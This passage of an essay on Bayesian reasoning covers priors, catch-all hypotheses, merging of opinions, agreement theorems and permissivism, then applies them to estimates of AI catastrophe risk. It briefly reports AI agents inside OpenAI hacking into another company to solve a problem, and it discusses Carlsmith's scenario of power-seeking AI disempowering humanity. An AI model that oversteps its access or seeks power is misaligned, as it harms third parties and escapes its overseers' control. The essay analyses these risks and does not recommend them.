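Before her colleague spoke, her credence that something other than corrosion or overloading had caused the cracks was 0.08. It is now 0.28, although she has learned nothing more about the bridge. Her original guess about the reserve was too low, because faulty steel was part of "something else" all along, and it alone makes the probability of the cracks, given some other cause, at least four times what she had assumed. She could not have discovered this from the probability axioms, which also do not determine the figure of 0.04.

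### Keeping the old ratios

The engineer's credences in corrosion and overloading remained equal when she added faulty steel. In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø derived a general rule of this kind, which they called reverse Bayesianism, from conditions on a person's preferences before and after she becomes aware of new possibilities. Under the rule, each old possibility loses the same fraction of its credence to the new one, so the ratios between the old possibilities stay the same. This shift is the reverse of conditionalization. Polson and Sokolov (2025), in *Bayesian Double Descent*, present the unchanged ratios as an advantage in statistics, where a researcher can add a model to her list without revising the ratios she has already calculated.

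In 2016, Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn developed two versions of what they call open-minded Bayesianism. One includes the catch-all, with symbols in place of its unknown prior and likelihood, and takes the credence for a new theory from it. The other drops the catch-all and makes every credence conditional on the set of theories under consideration. If someone thinks one of two theories is half as probable as the other, her credence in it, given that one of them is true, is 1/3. Adding a third theory as probable as the less probable one lowers this to 1/4. On this version, Earman's student becomes less confident of Newtonian theory because her list of theories has grown.

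Earman doubted that this was enough, because decisions seem to require unconditional credences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Savage and others had argued that people usually base decisions on simplifying assumptions. That is reasonable when the ignored possibilities would not change the decision. But the engineer cannot rely on such assumptions when deciding whether to close every other bridge built with the same steel.

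The rule of keeping ratios also has counterexamples. In one from Anna Mahtani, a guest is staying in a flat with Bob, a tenant, and his landlord. She hears singing in the shower and has a credence of 1/2 that it is Bob and 1/2 that it is the landlord. She thinks Bob is the only tenant, so her credence that a tenant is singing is also 1/2. It then occurs to her that there may be another tenant. If she keeps the ratios of both "Bob" and "a tenant" to "the landlord", then "Bob" and "a tenant" remain equally probable, and the other tenant gets a credence of 0. The rule can therefore apply only to some propositions, and it must specify which.

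Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson objected with another example. A man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. He becomes convinced that the two are having an affair and are not just warm friends. Someone then suggests a possibility that had not occurred to him, that they may be planning a surprise party for his birthday. This should make him less confident of an affair relative to warm friendship.

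The surprise party matters because it explains the visit and fits a warm friendship better than it fits an affair. The man had underestimated how probable the visit was if they were just friends, much as the engineer underestimated how probable the cracks were given some other cause. A defender of the rule can reply that the suggestion corrected a likelihood as well as adding a possibility, and the rule was never meant to cover such corrections. But new ideas often change how people interpret old evidence, so keeping the ratios is best treated as a default, reasonable when the new hypothesis doesn't change what the old ones predict.

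### How often scientists miss alternatives

The size of the reserve matters most for fundamental theories, which few people can check against every possible rival. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford argued that scientists have regularly failed to think of serious alternatives that fitted their evidence equally well and that later scientists accepted. Darwin, for example, supposed that cells throughout the body shed particles that collect in the reproductive organs and pass traits to offspring. According to Stanford, Darwin never seriously considered that parents and offspring might be alike because both develop from the same hereditary material. Stanford found similar failures in Francis Galton's and August Weismann's theories of inheritance, and concluded that today's scientists are probably missing alternatives too.

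Critics reply that the past is a poor guide. Science now has far more researchers and much better instruments, and Ludwig Fahrbach has argued that most of the scientific work ever done dates from recent decades, in which the best theories have been stable. Stanford answers that peer review and competition for grants have made scientists more reluctant to explore unorthodox ideas. Others, such as Anjan Chakravartty, question how much a missed alternative matters if it would keep the parts of the current theory that explain the theory's success. A Bayesian can accept this last point and still reserve a large probability for alternatives to the theory as a whole, since a theory that is partly wrong is false.

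Failing to find an alternative to a theory can also be evidence that few exist. Richard Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger gave this argument a Bayesian form in 2015. Scientists do not know how many adequate rivals a theory has. The more rivals there are, the less likely the theory is to be right and the more likely a serious search is to find one. A failed search is therefore evidence that there are few rivals, and so supports the theory.

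Suppose a physicist thinks it equally probable that her theory has one adequate rival or nine, and in each case considers all the candidates equally likely to be true. Her credence in the theory is then 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/10 = 0.30. If a search for rivals would fail with probability 0.6 when there is one and 0.2 when there are nine, its failure raises her credence that there is only one rival to 0.75, and her credence in the theory to 0.40. But if rivals are so hard to think of that the search would fail with probability 0.95 when there is one and 0.90 when there are nine, her credence in the theory rises only to about 0.305. Stanford's examples suggest that, for fundamental theories, the search is often this hard.

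## Judging disagreement between people with different priors

Two physicists can know the same facts about Mercury, agree about what each theory predicts and still have different credences in relativity. They may have started with different priors, or reserved different amounts of credence for theories nobody had thought of. Neither violates the probability axioms or conditionalization. An objective Bayesian can say that one of them had an unreasonable prior. A subjective Bayesian cannot, but traditionally replies that the disagreement will not last, because enough shared evidence brings people's credences together whatever their priors.

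### How evidence brings people together

Ann and Bob are about to watch a coin tossed many times. Ann's prior is equivalent to ten imaginary tosses with two heads, and Bob's is equivalent to ten with eight heads. Suppose 60% of the tosses then land heads.

| Tosses seen | Ann's credence in heads next | Bob's credence in heads next | Largest gap on any proposition about later tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
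| 0 | 0.200 | 0.800 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.400 | 0.700 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.564 | 0.618 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 0.596 | 0.602 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 0.5996 | 0.6002 | 0.05 |

After n tosses their credences in heads differ by 6/(10 + n), which soon becomes negligible. The last column shrinks more slowly because it shows their largest disagreement about any proposition. After 1,000 tosses, for example, Ann has a credence of about 0.57 that the long-run share of heads will be below 0.599, and Bob about 0.42.

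In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that, under general conditions, the largest gap between two people's credences about future events shrinks to zero as their shared evidence accumulates. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) explains that the two people's priors may differ as long as they agree about which events have probability 0. Each person is then certain that their credences will merge.

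Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir proved a related theorem in 1982 for hypotheses stated in a formal language rich enough to express arithmetic. When any two possible worlds differ in the result of some observation, a person is certain that her credence in each hypothesis will approach 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Two people who give credence 0 to the same hypotheses are therefore both certain that they will come to agree. Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, shows why the condition on observations matters with the example of someone who tries to learn from a coin's tosses both its bias and whether it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. No number of tosses will settle the second question.

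Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Savage suggested in 1963 that the merging of opinions is one reason why people call empirical research objective.

### What the theorems assume

Shared evidence may not bring two people to agreement if one of them rules out something the other allows. Suppose a statistician has a credence of 1/2 that a coin is exactly fair and spreads the rest evenly over the other biases, while her colleague spreads all his credence evenly over the possible biases, which gives him a credence of 0 that the coin is exactly fair. If it is fair, repeated tosses will make her almost certain of this, while he will stay at 0. They will come to agree about the next toss but disagree as much as possible about whether the long-run share of heads is exactly half.

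He is certain that they will merge, because he is certain that the coin is not exactly fair, while she has a credence of 1/2 that they will end up disagreeing completely. Nielsen and Stewart prove a more general result in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*. If one person can learn anything that a second person can, the second must be certain that the two will either reach consensus or polarize, but need not be certain of consensus. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) shows that the condition on zero credences is essentially necessary for merging.

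Nielsen and Stewart respond to the suggestion that reasonable people should agree about what has probability 0 by arguing that nothing determines whose zeros to adopt. When there are uncountably many possibilities, everyone must give some of them credence 0, and no single prior has zeros that everybody could share. John Earman considered the idea that shared zeros help to define a scientific community. The theorem would then be true of scientific communities by definition, but real groups of researchers might not be communities in this sense.

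The theorems also don't guarantee that credences will converge after any particular amount of evidence. If Ann's and Bob's priors were worth a million imaginary tosses each instead of ten, their credences in heads after 1,000 real tosses would still be 0.2004 and 0.7998. People who disagree about a rare or unprecedented event, such as an AI catastrophe, may never get enough shared evidence to reach agreement.

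Finally, the two people must agree about how probable the evidence is on each hypothesis. Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz showed that even slight uncertainty about these likelihoods can leave people's beliefs far apart, however much evidence they see.

### Certain of finding the truth

Glymour observed in 1980 that these theorems show only that a Bayesian is certain she will find the truth, not that she will find it. Belot argues that this certainty is a kind of arrogance.

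Suppose someone sees an endless sequence of zeros and ones, one digit at a time, and wants to know whether it eventually repeats a single digit forever. She can't be certain from any finite number of digits. Suppose also that she is open-minded, meaning that whatever she has seen, some further digits would raise her credence to at least 1/2 and others would lower it below 1/2. Belot describes a sequence that keeps her credence from ever settling on either side of 1/2. It contains digits that raise her credence to at least 1/2, then digits that lower it below 1/2, and so on without end.

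Sequences like this are typical in a standard mathematical sense. If two players take turns writing blocks of digits, the second player can make the sequence frustrate her whatever the first player writes. Yet if her credences are countably additive, she must give credence 0 to seeing such a sequence.

According to *Bayesian Humility* (2022), Belot's argument has no force against Bayesians who reject countable additivity, since they may be less than certain that they will converge to the truth. Simon Huttegger defends the certainty. In the limit a person will have made every observation, so he thinks that expecting to know the truth about observable matters is a minimal requirement for learning from experience. *Pride and Probability* finds that convergence to the truth is typical for several classes of question, but that every sufficiently complex class contains questions for which it is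 not. Whichever reply is right, a person's certainty that she will converge follows from her prior, so it cannot be independent evidence that the prior is good.

Some priors fail to lead a person to the truth even when chance governs the outcomes. David Freedman proved in 1963 that if a process has finitely many possible outcomes, like a coin or a die, a person will almost surely find the true chances as long as she gives some credence to every region around them. With infinitely many possible outcomes, she can meet this condition and still become certain of false chances as data accumulate. Most priors that meet the condition fail for most true hypotheses, in the topological sense of "most". Some priors do always succeed, but a person has to choose them carefully.

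Freedman and Persi Diaconis found a more natural example in 1986. In a simplified version, a researcher measures a length many times without knowing the length or how the instrument's errors are distributed, except that they are symmetric around zero. Her prior does not look dogmatic, because it covers every such distribution, but she centres it on one bell-shaped curve, the Cauchy distribution. Because no two readings are exactly alike, when she updates by Bayes's theorem she treats them almost as if the errors followed that curve. Suppose half the errors in fact cluster around 3 units above zero and half around 3 units below. A Cauchy curve centred on the true length fits the readings worse than one centred near either cluster. Her posterior therefore concentrates about 2.8 units above or below the true length, and it may swing between the two for ever.

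### Shared evidence that drives people apart

Even people whose opinions will eventually merge can first move apart. In an example from Nielsen and Stewart, two polling experts consider an election with four candidates, two from each party.

| | Party 1, candidate A | Party 1, candidate B | Party 2, candidate C | Party 2, candidate D | Credence that party 1 wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert, before the primaries | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 5/12 |
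| Second expert, before the primaries | 1/2 | 1/12 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 7/12 |
| First expert, after A and C win them | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Second expert, after A and C win them | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

The first expert thinks that party 1 has picked its weaker candidate, and the second thinks that it has picked its stronger one. Both update correctly on the same news, and the gap between their probabilities grows from 1/6 to 1/3. In general, evidence moves two people in opposite directions on a claim when one thinks the evidence is more probable if the claim is true and the other thinks the evidence is more probable if the claim is false.

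Agreement can also turn into disagreement. Suppose two people have credences of 0.1 and 0.9 that a certain bill will pass, and agree that a coin toss will be fair and independent of the vote. Both have a credence of 1/2 that either the bill will pass and the coin will land heads, or the bill will fail and the coin will land tails. If they learn that the coin landed heads, their credences in this claim become 0.1 and 0.9.

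An earlier theorem showed that Bayesians cannot polarize in this way when they disagree about only one quantity and agree about the likelihoods. *Bayesian Polarization* (2025) shows that when there are several quantities, they can polarize on all of them at once.

In real disputes, people sometimes move further apart after receiving the same evidence. *Change My View?* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia 2026) cites polls about Christine Blasey Ford's accusation against Brett Kavanaugh, then a nominee to the US Supreme Court. Before both testified to the Senate in September 2018, 42 percent of Americans were unsure whom to believe. Days later, 22 percent were unsure, 73 percent of Democrats believed Ford, and 74 percent of Republicans believed Kavanaugh. In Freeborn's Bayesian model, people with different background beliefs can move apart on a particular claim even as their credences become more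 alike overall.

The polls fit this model, but they would also fit ordinary bias. Dorst points out in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* that the standard theory cannot explain why, in real polarization, people can often predict which way their own views will shift, as when someone moves to a strongly partisan town and expects to adopt its politics. A person who expects to conditionalize cannot expect such a shift, because her expected posterior equals her prior. The polling experts do not face this problem, since neither could tell in advance which way the primaries would push them.

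### Agreeing to disagree

So far the two people have had the same evidence and different priors. In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved that if two people instead have the same prior and different evidence, and their current credences in some claim are common knowledge, then these credences are equal. Something is common knowledge between them if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

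Suppose a dealer draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, each with probability 1/4. Ann learns whether the card is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4). Bob learns only whether it is the 4. If the card is the 1, Ann's credence that it is a 1 or a 4 is 1/2, and Bob's is 1/3.

Ann and Bob know each other's credences, but these credences are not common knowledge. Ann knows Bob's because she knows that the card is not the 4, and Bob knows Ann's because it would be 1/2 whichever half the card was in. However, for all Bob knows, the card is the 3. Ann would then think that it might be the 4, in which case Bob would be certain of the claim. So Bob does not know that Ann knows his credence.

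To prove the theorem, suppose Ann's credence in the claim is a, Bob's is b, and both credences are common knowledge. Then there is a set S of possibilities, including the true one, such that in every possibility in S, both people know that the truth lies in S and their credences are a and b. The things Ann might have learned divide S into parts, and her credence is a in every part. Her prior credence in the claim given S is the average of her credences in the parts, weighted by the parts' probabilities, so it is also a. By the same reasoning, Bob's prior credence given S is b. They have the same prior, so a = b.

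In the card example, the smallest set that both would know to contain the truth is all four cards. Ann's average credence over that set is 1/2, and so is Bob's (3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1). Bob can have a credence of 1/3 only because his credence varies within the set.

Ann and Bob can gain the missing knowledge by talking. Ann announces 1/2, and Bob learns nothing from it. Bob then announces 1/3, which rules out the 4. Ann announces 1/2 again. If the card were the 3, she would now know it and announce 0, so Bob concludes that it is the 1 or the 2 and moves to 1/2. John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that with finitely many possibilities, such exchanges always end in agreement.

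The theorem's conditions are demanding. Telling each other their credences does not by itself give two people common knowledge of them. Each must also know what the other might have learned and trust the other to conditionalize. Approximate versions of the theorem relax these conditions. Pacuit and Yang (2025), in *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures*, describe one in which people need only have a credence of at least p that the other's credence is as stated, a credence of at least p that both have this credence, and so on. Their credences in the claim can then differ by at most 1 − p, which is 0.05 if p is 0.95.

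Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian (2026), in *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems*, give a version of the agreement theorem that also covers noisy communication. One margin of error, δ, limits how badly either person can misjudge whether a certain event has occurred, and another, ε, limits how often the event occurs without their credences being as stated. The credences can differ by at most (2δ + ε)/(1 + δ), which is about 0.04 if δ is 0.01 and ε is 0.02. *Aumann's theorem beyond ontology* (2026) drops the assumption, hard to justify in quantum physics, that the two people share a single set of underlying possibilities.

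### Must reasonable people share a prior?

The approximate theorems still assume a common prior. Yang and Brandenburger (2026) weaken this assumption in *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement*. They treat conditional credences as basic, as Rényi did, and require two people to have the same credences only given information that both could have. Suppose Ann starts out certain that a card is the 1 or the 2, and Bob starts out certain that it is the 3 or the 4. Conditional on the card being the 1 or the 2, both have a credence of 1/2 in each. If they both learn that it is the 1 or the 2, they will agree from then on. The theorem also requires that each person be certain of her own credences, and that anything she is certain of count as part of her information.

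This condition is weaker than a common prior, but it keeps the part that subjective Bayesians dispute. Two people who would respond differently to the same information violate the condition.

Aumann defended common priors with an idea from the game theorist John Harsanyi, that differences in rational people's credences should come only from differences in their information. Stephen Morris replied in 1995 that the usual theory of rational choice does not support this, since Savage's axioms do not require two people to have the same probability function. Faruk Gul added in 1998 that people were usually never in the state of shared ignorance that a common prior represents. Ann and Bob did start out ignorant of the card, but two economists who disagree about inflation were never both without information about the economy. For them, a common prior is a mathematical device, and it is unclear why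 rationality should require their credences to be derivable from one.

Robin Hanson offered a different argument in 2006. People get their priors partly from their genes and upbringing. If Bob thinks he could as easily have been born with Ann's prior as with his own, he has no reason to think his is better. To keep disagreeing with her, he must believe that the origin of his prior was special. The argument gives people who know that their priors came from an arbitrary source a reason to doubt them, but it does not show which prior they should adopt instead.

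### Does the evidence permit only one credence?

Philosophers have debated uniqueness, the more general claim that any body of evidence makes exactly one credence in a given proposition rational. Permissivists deny this.

Roger White gave the best-known arguments for uniqueness in 2005. Suppose two jurors have studied the same evidence and, as permissivists allow, one could rationally be confident that the defendant is guilty and the other that he is innocent. A juror who knows this could skip weighing the evidence and take a pill that gives her one of the two opinions at random, and she would still end up with a rational opinion. This seems absurd, since forming an opinion by chance is no way to find out whether someone is guilty. White also thought that a juror who regards both opinions as rational has no reason to keep the one she has, because nothing in the evidence favours it over the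 other.

Thomas Kelly answered with William James's idea that people have two aims in forming beliefs, to believe truths and to avoid errors, and may reasonably weigh them differently. On the same evidence, one person may then believe a claim while a more cautious one suspends judgement. This is plausible for plain belief, but it applies less easily to credences, because a coherent person expects her own credence to be the most accurate on any strictly proper score. Kelly also found uniqueness hard to believe for precise credences, since it seems unlikely that evidence about a trial could make a credence of 0.7 rational and one of 0.71 irrational.

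Miriam Schoenfield replied to the pill argument in 2014. She held that people can have different epistemic standards, or ways of responding to evidence, and that each person rightly regards her own as the most reliable guide to the truth. For Bayesians, a person's standards are in effect her prior. Suppose a juror's credence in guilt is 0.7, but 0.3 is also permitted. By her own credence, 0.7 has an expected Brier penalty of 0.21 and 0.3 has one of 0.37. A pill that leaves her with either credence at random has an expected penalty of 0.29, so she should refuse it. A juror whose credence is 0.3 should refuse it for the same reason.

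This answers the pill example, but White's worry returns when a person considers how she acquired her standards. The philosopher G. A. Cohen accepted the distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact, but suspected that he would have rejected it if he had studied at Harvard instead of Oxford. On Schoenfield's view he can keep his opinion, because by his own standards Oxford taught him well. But someone who expects a coin to land tails because it has just landed heads a hundred times can defend that expectation in the same way, so the reply needs a separate account of which standards are reasonable.

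Pettigrew tried to supply one in 2022 by appealing to attitudes to risk. A person choosing her first credences cannot use expected penalties, because she has no credences to calculate them with. On a simple version of his proposal, she weighs a credence's worst possible penalty against its best. Suppose she gives weight w to the worst case and uses the Brier score for A and not-A together. For a credence x of at least 1/2 in A, the worst penalty is 2x² and the best is 2(1 − x)², so she minimizes

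w × x² + (1 − w) × (1 − x)²

If w is 1/2 or more, the answer is x = 1/2, as the principle of indifference requires. If w is 0.4, then 0.6 and 0.4 are equally good answers, by symmetry. Different attitudes to risk thus permit different priors, and a bold person may have two to choose from. Once she has chosen 0.6, she expects it to be more accurate than 0.4, so she has no reason to switch. A defender of uniqueness will object that boldness is not evidence about A. That objection is strong when the evidence is perfectly balanced, but weaker when nobody can say what would count as balanced.

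Whether uniqueness or permissivism is true affects how people should react to disagreement. In Christensen's example, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out their shares of a restaurant bill, and one gets $43 and the other $45. Both should become less confident, because at least one has made a mistake. Conciliationists such as Christensen and Elga extend this to disagreement in general. If uniqueness is true, the same reasoning applies to two people with the same evidence and different credences, since at least one has responded wrongly. If permissivism is true, both may have responded well, and Nielsen and Stewart ask why their disagreement alone should then make either less confident. But an unexpected disagreement can still reveal a mistake, so a permissivist also has reason to check her reasoning.

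### The case for and against subjective Bayesianism

Subjective Bayesianism is false if uniqueness is true, because it permits countless credences on any evidence. Objective Bayesians would then have to name the one rational prior, which looks hopeless in general because different symmetries conflict. If permissivism is true, objective Bayesianism may still be true, since some versions, such as Carnap's family of rules, permit a range of priors. Permissivism also does not establish subjective Bayesianism, which permits every coherent prior, not just several.

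The best argument for the subjective view is that its rivals have not agreed on any stricter constraint on priors. Subjectivists can also explain much of the agreement among scientists, who often share likelihoods even when their priors differ. And they can criticize a person without calling her prior irrational, by showing her that it has consequences she would reject.

The main argument against subjective Bayesianism is that coherence excludes almost nothing. If evidence has positive probability and neither proves nor refutes a claim, some coherent prior will lead from that evidence to any given credence in the claim between 0 and 1. Suppose a person's prior is equivalent to having seen 200,000 heads in a million tosses of a coin. After seeing 600 heads in 1,000 actual tosses, her credence in heads is 0.2004, and a subjective Bayesian cannot call this irrational. The merging theorems imply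 that more tosses will eventually change her mind, but that is little help to someone who has to decide today whether to take her advice.

It therefore seems best to hold that some coherent priors are unreasonable and that more than one is reasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Bayesians who would require priors to have further epistemic virtues, beyond coherence and freedom from bias. For an unfamiliar coin, most people would accept a prior equivalent to ten imaginary tosses, but none of these proposals has yet fixed a boundary between that prior and one equivalent to a million.

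## Estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe

Nobody has observed an AI catastrophe, no symmetry determines a prior for one, and well-informed people's estimates of the risk differ by a factor of a hundred or more. The probability axioms and conditionalization do not determine a single estimate, but they do require the parts of an estimate to be consistent with each other, and some published estimates are inconsistent.

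### Which event, by when, and on what condition

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone. His colleague Evan Hubinger, who works on making AI systems act as people intend, then put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10 percent. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists higher estimates from two other researchers. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, estimated about 50 percent but gave no date in the cited interview. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly estimated 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

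We cannot tell from the figures alone which of the three is most worried, because each is a credence in a different proposition. By additivity, if one event entails another, the first cannot be more probable than the second. Extinction by 2030 entails extinction by 2100, and extinction entails "extinction or permanent loss of control". A coherent person's estimate therefore never falls as the horizon lengthens or the event widens. The summary above the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives Hubinger's horizon as "this decade", but he had written "within the next decade". Someone could accept a risk of more than 10 percent by 2036 and still reject the much stronger claim that the risk is more than 10 percent by 2030.

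Williams's condition, that there is neither regulation nor a slowdown, matters just as much. Suppose someone accepts his 70 percent, has a credence of 0.4 that the condition holds, and thinks the risk would otherwise be 10 percent. Her unconditional credence is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.34, about half the figure in the headline.

The word "catastrophe" also covers very different events. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds, of 272 experts in late 2025. The experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had a more than 10 percent chance of leading to a catastrophic outcome by 2030 under business as usual. But a catastrophic outcome could mean a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, so an expert could agree with all 18 judgements and still think extinction almost impossible.

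### Surveys that ask the same thing twice

In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. It published the 2024 results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Several rounds contain pairs of questions for which a coherent respondent's answer to one constrains their answer to the other.

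| Round | First wording | Second wording | What coherence requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment: 5% | Failure to control AI causes it: 10% | The second is no higher |
| 2023 | Time until a 50% chance that machines can do every task, when people name years for set probabilities: 17 years | The same, when people name probabilities for set years: 34 years | The two are equal |
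| 2024 | Year with a 50% chance that machines can do every task: 2042 | The same for every occupation: 2098 | The second is no later, if occupations consist of tasks |

The 2022 answers are medians reported in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace 2022). A catastrophe caused by failure to control AI is one kind of AI-caused catastrophe, so it cannot be more probable than AI-caused catastrophe in general. In 2023, researchers again gave the narrower catastrophe the higher probability, 10 percent against 5 percent. AI Impacts put the two versions to different random groups, so the results do not show that any one researcher was incoherent. But two random samples of the same population should give roughly the same answers to the same question, so at least some researchers' answers must have depended on the wording.

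The gap of 56 years in the 2024 round is harder to interpret. Researchers asked about tasks were told to assume that science continues without major disruption, while those asked about occupations were not. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) also suggest in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that people may have imagined physical work, or actual adoption instead of feasibility, only when they thought about occupations. These explanations don't apply to the comparison in the middle row of the table. Naming the year for a given probability and naming the probability for a given year describe the same curve, but the answers still differed by a factor of two.

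On the general question about extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, the median answer rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 10 percent in 2024, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The mean was 18.3 percent. A quarter of the researchers said 1 percent or less and a quarter said 25 percent or more, according to the quartiles quoted in Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* A single figure for the group depends on how one pools the answers. The plain average of 1, 10 and 25 percent is 12 percent, while the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a probability of 6.7 percent.

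In a 2022 survey, respondents divided 100 percent among five long-run outcomes of advanced AI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". The medians were 10, 20, 15, 10 and 5 percent. These add up to 60, so together they can't be any one respondent's opinion.

Estimates also depend on who answers. Only about 10 percent of the people invited in 2024 replied, and Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median estimate of around 50 percent among people who had chosen to attend a Harvard event on AI risk, measured before the event began. The surveys are good evidence that many AI researchers take the risk seriously but poor evidence of its size, because the wording of a question alone can double the estimate people give.

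### Carlsmith's six steps

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports one participant's objection that the 2023 survey's extinction questions did not say how AI would cause the disaster. In a 2021 report, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith had considered one mechanism, AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended. He broke the question of whether they would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six steps, each conditional on the ones before it.

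| Step | Credence, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan strategically and outperform people at important tasks | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 0.65 | 0.14 |
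| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 0.40 | 0.054 |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.051 |

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for each step gives about 5 percent. This product is sensitive to small changes. Adding five percentage points to each probability raises it to 8.4 percent, and subtracting five lowers it to 3.0 percent. In 2022, he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

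Critics object that multiplying many steps together makes estimates too low. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver multiplied six stages at 50 percent each to give Donald Trump about a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination, which Trump went on to win. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. He argues that people don't account for what they would learn if the earlier steps happened. If AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, the world's precautions would have failed, and the fifth step would look more probable than it does today. People also hesitate to use probabilities close to 1, and twenty nearly certain steps put at 0.9 each give only 12 percent.

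Multiplying the steps introduces no error of its own. By the ratio formula, a coherent person gets the same answer from two steps as from twenty, so any error lies in the numbers she puts in, and she can look for it by regrouping them. Carlsmith's last three steps multiply to 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 0.25. Someone who accepts those numbers but, when asked directly, gives a credence of 0.5 to catastrophe conditional on the first three steps has inconsistent credences and must revise at least one of them. Refusing to decompose carries the opposite danger, because a specific story can seem more probable than the general claim it falls under. The 2022 survey answers about losing control fit that pattern.

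Breaking the estimate into steps mostly shows people where they disagree. The reviewers of Carlsmith's report worked through his steps and reached totals from 0.00002 percent to more than 77 percent. His steps also cover only one route to catastrophe. Deliberate misuse and routes nobody has thought of belong in the catch-all hypothesis, and a total estimate has to add some probability for them.

### Priors from other events

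Some forecasters base their priors on how often comparable events have happened. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff collected reference classes for an AI catastrophe, which gave priors from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. A reference class determines a prior only for someone who already thinks the new case belongs in it, and nothing settles whether an AI catastrophe belongs in any of these classes.

In 2021 Tom Davidson, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, applied the same approach to the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a person. He adapted the rule of succession so that he could choose the probability of AGI in the first year. If that probability was 1 in 300 in 1956, the first year of AI research, then 64 years without AGI lower the yearly probability to 1 in 364, and the probability of AGI by the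 end of 2036 is 1 − 363/379, or about 4 percent. Davidson also tried treating growth in research staff and computing power as extra trials, and his central estimates were 8 percent by 2036 and 20 percent by 2100.

Davidson deliberately left out evidence about how AI research was going, so his figures were a starting point. Forecasts in 2026 are far higher. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its expert panel in April and May, and its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median credence of 80 percent that most panelists will agree that AGI exists before 2100. If AGI arrives by then, the median year is 2050. Read as one person's credences, these imply a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050. Going from 20 to 80 percent takes a Bayes factor of 16. The comparison is rough because the panel uses its own demanding definition of AGI.

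How much an earlier date for AGI raises the estimated risk depends on which steps of the argument it changes. In Carlsmith's chain, raising only the probability of the first step, from 0.65 to 0.90, gives a risk of 7 percent. But someone who thinks that a faster arrival leaves less time to make the systems safe should raise the probability of the third step as well.

### How far the evidence moves people

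The Los Angeles Times reports that in the summer of 2026 about 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company to solve a problem. Suppose two people agree that such an incident was three times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it will not.

| Credence before | Credence after a Bayes factor of 3 | Bayes factor needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.03% | 9,999 |
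| 1% | 2.9% | 99 |
| 30% | 56% | 2.3 |

The person who began at 30 percent now thinks a catastrophe is more likely than not, and the one who began at 1 percent still thinks it is very unlikely. They may also disagree about the factor of 3, since a sceptic can argue that any immature technology produces incidents like this one.

The fact that no AI catastrophe has happened yet, which sceptics sometimes cite, is very weak evidence against one, because almost nobody who worries about AI expected it by now. Suppose a person has a credence of 0.30 in a catastrophe by 2100, and thinks that if there is one, the chance that it comes before the end of 2026 is 1 percent. Reaching 2027 safely has a probability of 0.99 if a catastrophe is coming and 1 if it is not, so her credence falls only to 0.298. Someone who expected a risk of 20 percent a year from 2023 onwards should lower her credence much more.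 After three safe years, a credence of 0.30 in that hypothesis, with the rest in a hypothesis of no risk, falls to 0.18. Philosophers disagree about whether survival counts as evidence at all when the catastrophe is extinction, since nobody would be left to observe it, but with a Bayes factor of 0.99, as in the first example, the answer makes almost no difference.

Near-term forecasts of AI progress have not shown which camp is more accurate either. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with people who expected it later. The second group predicted the events of 2025 slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

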